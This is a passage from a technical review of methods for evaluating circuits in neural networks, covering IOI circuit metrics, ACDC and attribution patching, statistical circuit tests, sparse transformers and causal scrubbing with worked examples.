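The 26 heads are 18 per cent of the 144 in GPT-2 small. Because a head may matter at only one word, Wang and colleagues also counted pairs of a head and a token position. The circuit contains 1.1 per cent of those pairs. Neither figure includes the MLPs, which the circuit experiments left running. Knocking out any single MLP after the first did little harm, but knocking out all 11 together made the model unable to do the task. Counting all 12 MLPs as part of the circuit gives 38 of 156 components, or 24 per cent.

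Circuit completeness compares the circuit with the network after the same parts $K$ have gone from both. It requires that

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

be small for every $K\subseteq C$. The two networks in this formula differ only in what lies outside the circuit, so a large gap means that outside components affect the answer. Even 26 heads have 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and sets built up greedily to make the gap as large as possible. Random subsets and whole classes gave small gaps. The greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the original margin. With the wrong heads missing, then, the supposedly irrelevant 99 per cent of head-position pairs can shift the answer by almost as much as the whole behaviour. The greedy sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation, and the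 test doesn't identify which outside components are responsible.

Minimality asks whether each component $v$ in the circuit is needed there. For every $v$, there must be some set $K\subseteq C\setminus\{v\}$ for which

$$|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

is large. The free choice of $K$ lets backup heads pass, since their removal matters once $K$ has taken out the heads they stand in for. All the heads in the IOI circuit changed the margin by at least 1 per cent of its original value, which is a lenient standard.

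The criteria can favor different circuits. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so a search for small, faithful circuits would return it instead of the fuller one. Tests on random subsets and whole classes of heads were enough to show that it was incomplete, but the greedy search found similarly large gaps for both circuits.

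A circuit can pass all three criteria and still contain parts that don't work on the task. Niels and Iván, writing on the forum LessWrong, give an example in which node A does the task and two other nodes always output +1 and −1, which cancel. Removing just one of the constants ruins the result, so the circuit of all three nodes counts as faithful, complete and minimal. A alone also meets all three criteria. The six-node "exclusive or" network had the same problem, but this example shows two others. If the two constants are merged into a single node, the full circuit is no longer minimal, although the computation is unchanged. The circuit of A and +1 is incomplete, but deleting +1 makes it complete, so a poor completeness score doesn't always mean that something is missing.

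### Automated search

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm named ACDC. It needs a set of prompts and, for each prompt, a corrupted counterpart that lacks the information on which the task depends. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The corrupted prompt has 1501 as the starting year, so that almost any ending is acceptable. ACDC then works backwards through the network:

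1. Start at the output with every edge in place.
2. Take one edge into the current node and feed it the value from the corrupted prompt.
3. If the KL divergence from the full network's output rises by less than a threshold $\tau$, delete the edge for good.
4. Go on to the next edge, and then to the next node towards the input.

On Greater-Than, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges (0.2 per cent), all of which earlier manual work had identified. The result depends on $\tau$, and on one task it also changed with the order in which ACDC visited the edges, because each decision depends on earlier deletions. Because the search is greedy, its deletions don't give the upper bound that the smallest sufficient set would. Small losses can also add up, since each deletion may cause a loss of almost $\tau$.

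Testing every edge separately takes many runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from gradients, as Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. If edge $e$ carries $a_e$ on the normal prompt and $a'_e$ on the corrupted one, its estimated effect on the performance measure $L$ is

$$S(e)\approx (a'_e-a_e)\cdot\nabla_{a_e}L.$$

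A gradient describes the effect of small changes, but the step from $a_e$ to $a'_e$ may be large, so the version with integrated gradients, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the normal and corrupted inputs. Edge pruning, a third approach, attaches an adjustable mask to every edge and trains the masks so that as few edges as possible reproduce the network's output.

With these methods, the analyst largely chooses what share of edges to keep. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC, EAP and edge pruning on GPT-2 small at six fixed sizes, from 100 to 5,000 edges, or 0.3 to 15 per cent of the graph. Such a search shows how well a circuit of a given size performs.

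The corrupted prompts matter as much as the size. Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on two tiny transformers that a compiler had built from known programs. It did poorly when ablated edges carried values from corrupted inputs, but recovered the circuits perfectly when they carried zeros. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* explains that in one of these networks, an edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The edge looks unnecessary when its value is replaced with one from a corrupted input, because nothing changes, whereas a zero removes the positions. When the reference circuits were defined using the same kind of ablation as the search, all three algorithms tested recovered both circuits perfectly. So even when the program is known, whether that edge belongs to the remainder depends on whether working out positions counts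 as part of the task.

### Two routes, either of them enough

The smallest faithful circuit keeps only one branch of an OR gate, and a search that deletes edges from a working network tends to keep only one too. The search removes the first branch because the output stays the same without it, then keeps the second because the output now depends on it. Which branch survives depends on the order of the search or, with trained masks, on the masks' starting values.

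Chen and colleagues recover the missing branch by running the experiment in both directions. *Noising* starts from a normal run and replaces activations with corrupted ones. *Denoising* starts from a corrupted run and restores normal activations. When both branches of an OR gate are corrupted, the gate is off. Restoring either branch switches it on, so denoising detects both. An AND gate requires noising instead, because corrupting one input switches the gate off, but restoring one input while the other stays corrupted has no effect. An ADDER gate sums its inputs, so both noising and denoising detect them.

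| Gate | Corrupt one input in a normal run | Restore one input in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | output changes | no change |
| OR | no change | output changes |
| ADDER | output changes | output changes |

Edges found only by denoising are therefore OR edges, those found only by noising are AND edges, and those found by both are ADDER edges. On three tasks in GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues compared circuits found by noising alone with circuits of the same size found by the combined method. The circuits were about equally faithful, but removing the combined method's circuit from the network did more damage, as one would expect if it contained routes that noising had missed. Repeated searches with the combined method also gave more consistent results. In the IOI circuit, OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, while AND gates joined heads with different functions.

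This takes roughly twice as much computation as an ordinary search, far less than testing every group of components. But the sorting depends on matching the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, ADDER edges are misclassified as AND edges. Gates such as "exclusive or" don't fit the scheme.

Chen and colleagues also assume that the receiving node acts directly on the output, and the ten-unit network shows why this matters. Its answer depends on units 1, 2 and 3 and at least one of units 4, 5 and 6. If the corrupted run disables all six, restoring unit 4 doesn't bring the answer back. An experimenter could first find units 1 to 3 by noising, then keep them normal and corrupt everything else. Restoring any one of units 4, 5 and 6 would then bring the answer back, so about twenty runs would identify all six working units without a search over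 triples. But real networks have many such layers of gates, and the experimenter doesn't know in advance which units to hold fixed. Even this procedure would miss a backup that stays silent until something fails, because denoising restores the backup's normal value, which is silent.

### How far the numbers move

The 87 per cent for the IOI circuit depends on how one measures it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* varied the settings one by one. Filling the ablated components with values from single corrupted prompts instead of averages lowered the score, and so did ablating at every token position. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised it substantially. When the edge ablation also followed the token positions in the circuit's definition, the closest match to Wang and colleagues' claim, the median score was well above 100 per cent. A score above 100 per cent means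 that the circuit favours the right name by a larger margin than the full model does. Some components outside the circuit were presumably reducing this margin in the full model, so they were neither idle nor unrelated to the task.

The circuit also matches the network much better on average than on individual sentences. The middle half of the sentence scores could span 50 percentage points, with outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged the margins before taking the ratio. Taking the ratio for each sentence and then averaging gives a substantially higher figure.

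Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced such scores with statistical tests that a circuit can pass or fail. They set three strict ones:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full network should each outperform the other on about half the inputs.
- Independence: with the circuit knocked out, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the performance of the intact network.
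- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the experimenters have added to it.

Two circuits in compiled networks passed all three tests. Of four circuits discovered in trained transformers, none passed equivalence, and only one, a circuit for continuing repeated text in a toy model, passed independence. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits failed all three tests. Their failure on independence means that the network outside each circuit still holds information relevant to the task. The failures are more informative than the passes, because a circuit passes equivalence or independence when the data show no clear violation, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss a violation.

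Neither circuit was minimal. About 20 per cent of the edges in the IOI circuit and 50 per cent of those in the Greater-Than circuit could be removed with little loss of faithfulness. However, both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the network's edges, so they had captured something about the task.

One result is a reason to interpret knockout scores with caution. For both tasks, replacing the whole network's activity with activity from a corrupted prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's activity. Spoofing probably explains part of this, since only the second replacement mixes signals from two prompts.

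Circuits also change with the sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard resampled each dataset 100 times and repeated the search on each version. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. It averaged 0.56 over three models and three tasks, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72 per cent of their edges. Changing the search settings could alter the circuit far more, and one reasonable combination for Greater-Than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave an overlap of only 0.09 with the typical circuit. Some of the variation comes from the network itself, since the exact effect of an edge on IOI in GPT-2 small varied between sentences by about half its average. The gradient estimates varied by more than their average.

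These figures may exaggerate the problem for good circuits. The circuits found on resampled data gave a different answer from the full network on 44 per cent of inputs on average, so many of them described it poorly. Still, a remainder calculated from a single search on a single dataset needs an error bar, and circuit papers rarely report one.

A more basic check is to run the same method on the same architecture with random weights, and to require a clearly stronger result from the trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) proposes this check. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis appeared to detect responses to social emotions in a dead salmon. The paper cites work in which circuit discovery, among other methods, produced plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. It demonstrates the check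 on probing (training a classifier to read a property from activations), where the comparison removed some false findings and reduced the apparent effects. For circuits, the comparison would show how much of a small, faithful circuit reflects training and how much comes from searching a very large space of subgraphs.

### Inputs on which the circuit fails

An average also hides inputs on which the circuit's output differs greatly from the network's. To find them, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, paired each of 1,000 normal prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and measured the KL divergence between the network's and the circuit's outputs for all million pairs.

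| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring (next argument in a Python function's description) | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Even the mean divergence for IOI, 5.15, is high. It means that the circuit typically gives the tokens the network favours about 170 times less probability than the network does. This is partly because the test is harsher than the original one. It compares probabilities for the whole vocabulary instead of the margin between two names, and it pairs prompts freely, so the ablated components may carry a different place and object as well as different names.

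The worst cases are more informative because they have a pattern. For IOI, they often involved a kiss or a necklace. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary sentences and become active in romantic ones. The dataset has only eight objects, each equally likely, so kisses and necklaces make up a quarter of the prompts, yet the average hid these failures. In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs shared a single corrupted prompt, whose argument named "file" leaked into the circuit's answer through the ablated components. The Greater-Than circuit did much better, and its top answer matched the network's even in its ten worst cases.

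Sampling can also give a guarantee about the circuit's failures. Suppose one draws $n$ independent pairs, sorts the divergences, and takes the value at rank $\lceil(p+\epsilon)n\rceil$. That value is at least as high as the true $p$-th quantile with probability no lower than

$$1-e^{-2n\epsilon^2}.$$

An exact calculation gives much smaller sample sizes than this formula. With $\epsilon=0.005$, 1,049 pairs are enough to bound the 99th percentile with 95 per cent confidence. Bounding the 99.9th with 99.9 per cent confidence takes 31,236 pairs at $\epsilon=0.0005$. This is a real upper bound on how much the circuit's output differs from the network's, but not on the amount of unrelated computation. It also sets no limit on the difference for the remaining 0.1 per cent of inputs, and it covers only prompts from the same templates.

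### Networks trained to have small circuits

If circuits in ordinary networks are too tangled to measure, researchers can train networks whose circuits are less tangled. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with mostly nonzero weights) that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit's few nodes from the network severely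 damaged performance on that circuit's task.

One of these circuits closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP, one neuron is active on any opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

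The circuit's four main parts have 41 edges to the rest of the network, though, and the task uses only 9 of them. The other 32 are used on other inputs or not at all. In a second circuit, which tracks whether a list is nested inside another, six channels have 283 connections, and the task needs only a handful. A count of components treats all of these parts as serving the task, even though the task doesn't use most of their connections. Counting weights instead reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be interpreted individually, unlike weights in dense models, but also notes that one weight can take part in many circuits.

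Gao and colleagues tested the nested-list circuit by using it to predict how the model would fail on new inputs, a test that most circuits never get. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, so they predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The intact model did fail in this way, and so did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for a mechanism than a high score on the inputs used to find it. However, sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect to train frontier models this way. They also say their ablations don't justify full confidence in the circuits. They think that would require some form of causal scrubbing, which tests what each part computes as well as which parts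 matter.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) make the activations sparse instead of the weights. Their five-layer model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP and lets only the eight most active through at each token. On the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", it gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. It keeps 95 per cent of that probability when all but 11 chosen neurons are zeroed, and 20 per cent when only those 11 are zeroed. On 14 of 15 further prompts, the model reached 95 per cent with at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12.

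Eleven neurons are 0.03 per cent of the model's 40,960, but most of the others are inactive on this prompt. At most 40 neurons are active per token, or at most about 400 activations over the ten words, so the circuit is a much larger share of the active neurons. Small sufficient sets also occur in networks that are not sparse, as Oskin's sets of eight components show.

With the circuit removed, the model still gives "eat" a probability of about 0.2. That is far above chance for one particular word, so something outside the 11 neurons also raises its probability. It could be other neurons or the attention heads, which these ablations leave in place. Korznikov and colleagues use "completeness" for the share of the probability that survives, here 20 per cent, with zero as the ideal. This measure is simpler than Wang and colleagues' criterion because it removes the whole circuit once and tries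 no subsets.

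## Causal scrubbing: testing a stated account of the computation

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a method that can separate task-relevant information from other information within a single component. Researchers state what information each important part of the network carries, and the method scrambles everything else, including any other information in those parts. If the network still performs as well as before, the stated information was enough. By contrast, when Gao and colleagues kept a circuit and ablated the rest, every kept neuron passed on all of its normal activity, including any part unrelated to the task.

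### The algorithm

In the full write-up, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, build a hypothesis out of three things:

- a graph $G$ of the network's computation, ending in the quantity to explain, which is usually the loss
- a simpler graph $I$, the interpretation, whose nodes compute features that a person can name
- a correspondence $c$ that matches each node of $I$ to a node of $G$.

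Every edge in $I$ must also exist in $G$. The nodes of $G$ with no counterpart in $I$ are the ones that, on this hypothesis, don't matter. The test then works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input at random from the task distribution, and keep its label for scoring.
2. Look at each node that feeds the current one, starting from the output.
3. If the feeding node has a counterpart in $I$, draw a new input on which the counterpart has the same value as on the reference input. Return to step 2 for the feeding node, with the new input as its reference.
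4. If it has no counterpart, use its activation on an unrelated random input. All such nodes that feed the same place share one random input.
5. On reaching the network's input, compute forwards from the collected pieces and record the loss.

The scrubbed loss is the average loss over many runs. The replacements are resampling ablations, but they apply to important nodes as well as unimportant ones. Chan and colleagues prove that the resulting mixture of inputs is as random as it can be while each node of $I$ still receives its usual combinations of values.

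### An example by hand

In an example adapted from Chan and colleagues, a network's input is three digits, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 7. Node A outputs 1 if $z_1>3$, node B outputs 1 if $z_2>3$, and node C computes something from $z_3$. Node D doesn't use C's output, and outputs "yes" if A or B is 1. The right answer is "yes" whenever $z_1$ or $z_2$ is above 3. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the intact network has a loss of 0.

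Start with the correct hypothesis, on which A, B and D compute those tests and C doesn't matter. One run might go as follows:

- The reference input is (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is "yes".
- For D, draw another input with the answer "yes", such as (2, 7, 1).
- For A, draw an input that agrees with (2, 7, 1) on whether the first digit is above 3. It isn't, so (0, 5, 3) will do, and A outputs 0.
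- For B, draw an input whose second digit is above 3, as in (2, 7, 1). With (6, 4, 4), B outputs 1.
- For C, draw any input at all.

D receives a 0 and a 1 and outputs "yes", which is correct for (5, 6, 7). A's output is the opposite of its normal value on that input, but the loss is still 0, as it would be on every other run.

Suppose the researchers leave out B and claim that the answer depends only on whether $z_1>3$. B then takes its value from an unrelated input. If the first digit is above 3, the network still correctly answers "yes". Otherwise the right answer depends on the second digit, but the network uses the second digit of the unrelated input, so it is wrong in half of these cases. The scrubbed loss is therefore 1/4.

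### Loss recovered

Chan and colleagues express the result on a scale from a randomised baseline to the original network:

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{random}}-L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

$L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after shuffling the network's outputs among the inputs. The example network answers "yes" three-quarters of the time, so shuffling makes it wrong with probability $2\times\frac34\times\frac14=\frac38$. The hypothesis without B recovers $(\frac38-\frac14)/\frac38$, or 33 per cent.

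This percentage isn't a share of the network's computation. The incomplete hypothesis includes one of the two digits that matter, yet it scores 33 per cent. A rule that always answers "yes" would get the same score, because it would also be wrong a quarter of the time. Chan and colleagues say the figure is "not very meaningful as a fraction". It can be negative or exceed 100 per cent.

The unrecovered part measures the harm from ignoring information that the network uses for the task. Some of that harm may come from spoofing, since later layers receive signals from several inputs at once. As with any measure of lost performance, a side process adds nothing to the unrecovered part, because the correct hypothesis recovers 100 per cent whatever node C computes. The size of the unrecovered part therefore doesn't indicate whether the network runs a side process.

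Scrubbing doesn't show that a part is used, either. If researchers wrongly list C as important, the test swaps C's activations less freely, and the score stays at 100 per cent. Lowering the upper bound from the background section, $r\le n-u$, requires showing that a component contributes to the task, which takes a different experiment.

### The bracket checker

The original case studies concern two small transformers. One has three layers with two attention heads each and classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. It is right on 99.99 per cent of randomly generated strings.

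Chan and colleagues believed, based on earlier work on this network, that it reads each string from right to left. They thought that a first-layer head computes the proportion of opening brackets from each position to the end, the MLPs turn these proportions into yes-or-no features, and later heads carry the results of two tests to the output. Two heads carry the result of the count test, which checks whether the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. One head carries the result of the horizon test, which checks whether the nesting depth stays at or above zero throughout.

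They began with a claim about only those three heads, then added detail. The row for a constant answer follows from the share of balanced strings in the data, about 26 per cent.

| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Three heads carry the two tests | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The count heads also check that the first bracket is open | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
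| As above, with an account of the count heads' inputs | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| As above, with an account of the horizon head's inputs instead | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Both accounts of the inputs | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| A constant 26% probability of "balanced" | 0.573 | 87% | 74% |
| Shuffled outputs | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The most detailed hypothesis scores 72 per cent, yet it leaves a network that does worse than a constant answer: a loss of 1.22 against

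$$-(0.26\ln 0.26+0.74\ln 0.74)=0.573.$$

The researchers later pointed this out and said they should probably have published the comparison. The 72 per cent looks good because the scale's zero point is a very high loss. The network is nearly certain of every answer, so after shuffling each mistake has a loss of about 11, and anything less overconfident scores well. The scrubbed version is still right more often than the constant (82 per cent against 74), and the researchers expect it would also beat the constant on loss if its confidence were recalibrated. So the hypothesis captures part of the mechanism, but the 72 per cent doesn't measure how much.

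The lost 28 points are just as hard to interpret. The account of the horizon head requires a separately drawn input for every position in the string, and the final hypothesis combines up to 51 inputs in one run. The head responds to any sign of failure, so one stray signal among 40 positions can turn a confident "balanced" into a confident "unbalanced", and a slight error in the account of each position produces a large loss.

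Some parts of the account hardly affect the score. When Chan and colleagues gave the count heads a random value from the first-layer head that supposedly computes the proportions, the score fell only from 88 to 84 per cent. They also could not tell from the initial 88 per cent that the check on the first bracket was missing, and found that improvement because they already had a reason to look for it.

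### Induction heads

The other network is a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Two of its second-layer heads perform induction, which means they continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. For example, if the text contains "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", then when "urs" appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier "ley" and makes "ley" the likely next token.

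Chan and colleagues selected text where induction tends to help. Resampling the two heads raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The percentages below are shares of that 0.053 increase, not of the whole model's performance.

An attention head sets its attention weights by comparing a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each available position. In the standard account of induction, the queries and values come straight from the tokens, and the keys come from a first-layer head that attends to the previous token. When these claims were tested separately, the one about values recovered 90 per cent, the one about keys 79 per cent and the one about queries 51 per cent, but all three together recovered only 35 per cent.

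The missing information came from several places. Allowing for the average behaviour of all the first-layer heads raised the score to 62 per cent, and letting the induction heads match on the last three tokens raised it to 76. Leaving four first-layer heads unscrubbed gave 91 per cent, but that account doesn't specify what those heads do. A more specific account, which treats three of them as if they attended only to the current token, recovered 86 per cent. Adding rules for the previous-token head's odd behaviour around quotation marks and a few short words raised that to 89.

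So nearly all of the 65 points that the standard account failed to recover came from computation that served the task. Using them as an estimate of unrelated computation would greatly overstate it.

### How a false hypothesis can pass

A false hypothesis can also get a high score, most simply when changes in error cancel in the average. Suppose a network should add three digits and a final number that is either +1 or −1, but its output is always 2 too high, so its average error is 2. To test the false hypothesis that the network ignores the final number, scrubbing replaces that number with a random one. Half the time the number is the same and the error stays at 2. A quarter of the time −1 becomes +1 and the error rises to 4, and a quarter of the time +1 becomes −1 and the error falls to 0. The average is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100 per cent of the loss.

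This can't happen in a network with no errors, because scrubbing can't improve it on any input. Chan and colleagues give a similar case in which an induction head adds 10 to a logit, an inhibitory head subtracts 3, and other parts add 3. A hypothesis that includes only the induction head gets the total right but leaves out the inhibitory head and the other parts. They expect such exact cancellation to be rare, particularly on the training distribution, because training tends to remove parts that only do harm. That expectation is less reassuring for narrow tasks like IOI, where the negative name-movers lower the right answer's score.

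Scrubbing can also average away noise that the network really has to live with. Take a single neuron that has to serve two features, as in superposition. The target is $ax_1^2+bx_2^2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the network computes

$$(cx_1+dx_2)^2+e=c^2x_1^2+d^2x_2^2+2cd\,x_1x_2+e.$$

The term $2cd\,x_1x_2$ is interference between the features. If researchers claim that it is only noise and draw it from a random input, the average squared error doesn't change, which is the correct result, so they can test an account of a neuron that does two jobs. But they could also write the interference as $cd\,x_1x_2+cd\,x_1x_2$ and draw the halves from different inputs. This reduces its variance from $4c^2d^2$ to $2c^2d^2$, and the scrubbed network has a lower error than the real one.

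Something like this happened with the bracket checker, where an early account of the horizon head's inputs recovered 77 per cent. Splitting each input into two separately drawn terms raised the score to 81 per cent, and splitting it into four raised it to 84, although a more specific hypothesis ought to score lower. Chan and colleagues rejected the improvement as unjustified.

Scrubbing with a false hypothesis can even give the network information it lacks. In another of their examples, the task is to guess a bit that the network has no way of computing. In easy rounds, a right guess scores 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right guess scores 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" always scores 0. The network guesses in easy rounds and declines in hard ones, for an average of 0.25 points. Suppose the hypothesis says that the network outputs the right answer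 in hard rounds. Scrubbing then replaces a hard round's input with another input that has the same output according to the hypothesis. Half of these replacements are easy rounds in which the network happened to guess the bit that is correct for the hard round. The scrubbed network therefore gives the right answer in half the hard rounds, scoring 10 each time, and its average rises to about 2.6 points.

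Another objection is that a hypothesis can pass the test without specifying how the network computes its result. For positive numbers, $x_0>x_1$ and $1/x_0<1/x_1$ always agree, so a single node labelled with one of them will pass even if the network computes the other. Splitting the node into steps would distinguish them, and in general a hypothesis with more nodes makes a stronger claim. A hypothesis that treats the entire network as one node recovers 100 per cent but explains nothing, so any score needs a measure of how specific the hypothesis is. Chan and colleagues considered a budget based on entropy but did not settle on a measure.

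The results also depend on the dataset. If two features always occur together in it, scrubbing can't show which one a component detects. Scrubbing also requires pairs of inputs that match exactly on the stated feature. As Redwood Research notes, web text may contain only one passage with a given first name at three particular positions, which leaves nothing to swap in. Continuous features have the same problem, because the basic method doesn't allow approximate matches. And if a rare input is missing from the dataset, scrubbing won't reveal a process that input would trigger.

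### Proposed repairs

The obvious remedy for cancellation is to compare losses input by input before averaging:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|L_{\text{scrubbed}}(x)-L_{\text{original}}(x)\big|$$

For the network that adds 2, this gives 1 instead of 0, which shows that the hypothesis is false. A stricter version compares the outputs themselves, for instance by KL divergence, so it also detects changes that leave the loss on an input the same.

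Chan and colleagues decided against comparing full outputs because an explanation would then have to account for any noise in the network's behaviour, and even a network with random weights would need explaining in full. This is a good reason if we want to know why a network does well, but a weaker one if we want to know what else it does, since we are then interested in parts that affect the output without improving it.

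"Causal Scrubbing" proposes testing a hypothesis with an adversary. Two hypotheses can be joined into one that permits a swap only if both permit it. After someone proposes a hypothesis, the adversary looks for a second one that changes the score as much as possible when joined to the first. If the score changes a lot, the first hypothesis omitted something important. In the bracket checker, an adversary could require the separated terms to be sampled together, which would bring the 84 per cent back down to 77.

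This wouldn't help with the network that adds 2. If the original final number is $e$ and its replacement is $e'$, the error is $2+e'-e$. A joined hypothesis divides the inputs into smaller groups. Random swaps within each group give $e'$ the same average as $e$, so the mean error stays at 2. Choosing the worst permitted swap for each input does work, because it turns every −1 into +1 and leaves every +1 unchanged, which raises the mean error to 3.

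Using an adversary also raises practical problems. Researchers may rewrite the network's graph into any equivalent form before testing it, and Chan and colleagues don't know how to combine two hypotheses that depend on incompatible rewrites. They also suspect that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation. They regard interpretability arguments as open to later correction, unlike proofs, which give a stricter test where they are feasible.

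### Causal abstraction and later use

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) places causal scrubbing in a general theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated one. The theory's main experiment is the interchange intervention, in which an experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces one component's value with the value it takes on another input, and makes the matching change in the simple model. If the simple model is correct, the two should produce the same output.

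In the three-digit example, one could run the network on (5, 0, 0) but give node A the value it takes on (1, 0, 0). The simple model predicts that the answer will change from "yes" to "no". If the network's answer also changes, that is evidence that the network uses A, and evidence of this kind lowers the bound on unrelated components. Scrubbing never tests such a prediction. Geiger and colleagues describe it as a recursive series of interchange interventions in which the inputs always agree on the relevant feature. Scrubbing never intervenes on the simple model and uses it only to select those inputs, so it tests only whether the swaps preserve the network's performance.

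But a successful abstraction doesn't account for the whole network either. Geiger and colleagues build abstractions by merging variables, merging their values, and dropping variables. So the simple model can leave out a side process that doesn't affect the modelled output and still be correct.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats these scores as averages over a population of interventions, so a claim based on a score needs to specify that population. *Position* (2026) argues that papers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Causal abstraction, for example, assumes that the network and the simple model still match during the intervention.

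Barez and colleagues list causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to check a causal claim, but few papers since 2025 report using scrubbing. *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (2025) notes that researchers have rarely applied scrubbing to foundational questions, and it uses activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes how scrubbing could check networks used in biostatistics. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) adapts the principle behind scrubbing to transformers trained on sequences from a known random process, where the correct high-level description is available for comparison.

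*Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026) applies causal scrubbing directly to networks that decode speech from brain activity. Its experiments transfer the network's activations between spoken, mimed and imagined speech. They copy 16 channels of one layer, a quarter of the time steps of another, or both from a chosen example, and fill in the rest of those layers from a random example. This tests whether the copied regions suffice for the transfer. This is closer to a circuit test than to full causal scrubbing, because the hypothesis doesn't specify which feature each region carries.

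Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, gave some reasons for the low uptake in a later comment under Redwood Research's post, speaking personally. Scrubbing is awkward to implement, and it makes explanations look bad, which Shlegeris attributed to the explanations being bad. The poor scores helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research within months. Shlegeris still considered loss recovered the most reasonable metric available, but regretted having been so sure of how to interpret the numbers.

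## Attribution graphs: counting what the explanation leaves out

Causal scrubbing requires a person to write an account of the computation before testing it. An attribution graph is an account that software generates for one prompt and one output token. The graph includes entries for the parts of the computation that the software failed to describe, and their sum measures how much the explanation leaves out. This sum depends heavily on the trained approximation used to describe the computation.

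### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a list of activations $x$ as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. It computes a strength $f_i$ for each feature, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f+c$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises $\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$. The first term rewards an accurate copy and the second penalises activity, so only a few features are active at once. Many of the resulting features are readable. For example, one might be active only on text about Texas. The difference $x-\hat x$ is the reconstruction error.

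An autoencoder describes the network's state at one point, but not the computation that produced it. A transcoder instead takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, so it can stand in for the MLP. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a cross-layer version at Anthropic. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ the true output of that layer's MLP, then

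$$a^\ell=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}x^\ell),\qquad \hat y^\ell=\sum_{k\le\ell}W^{k\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^k .$$

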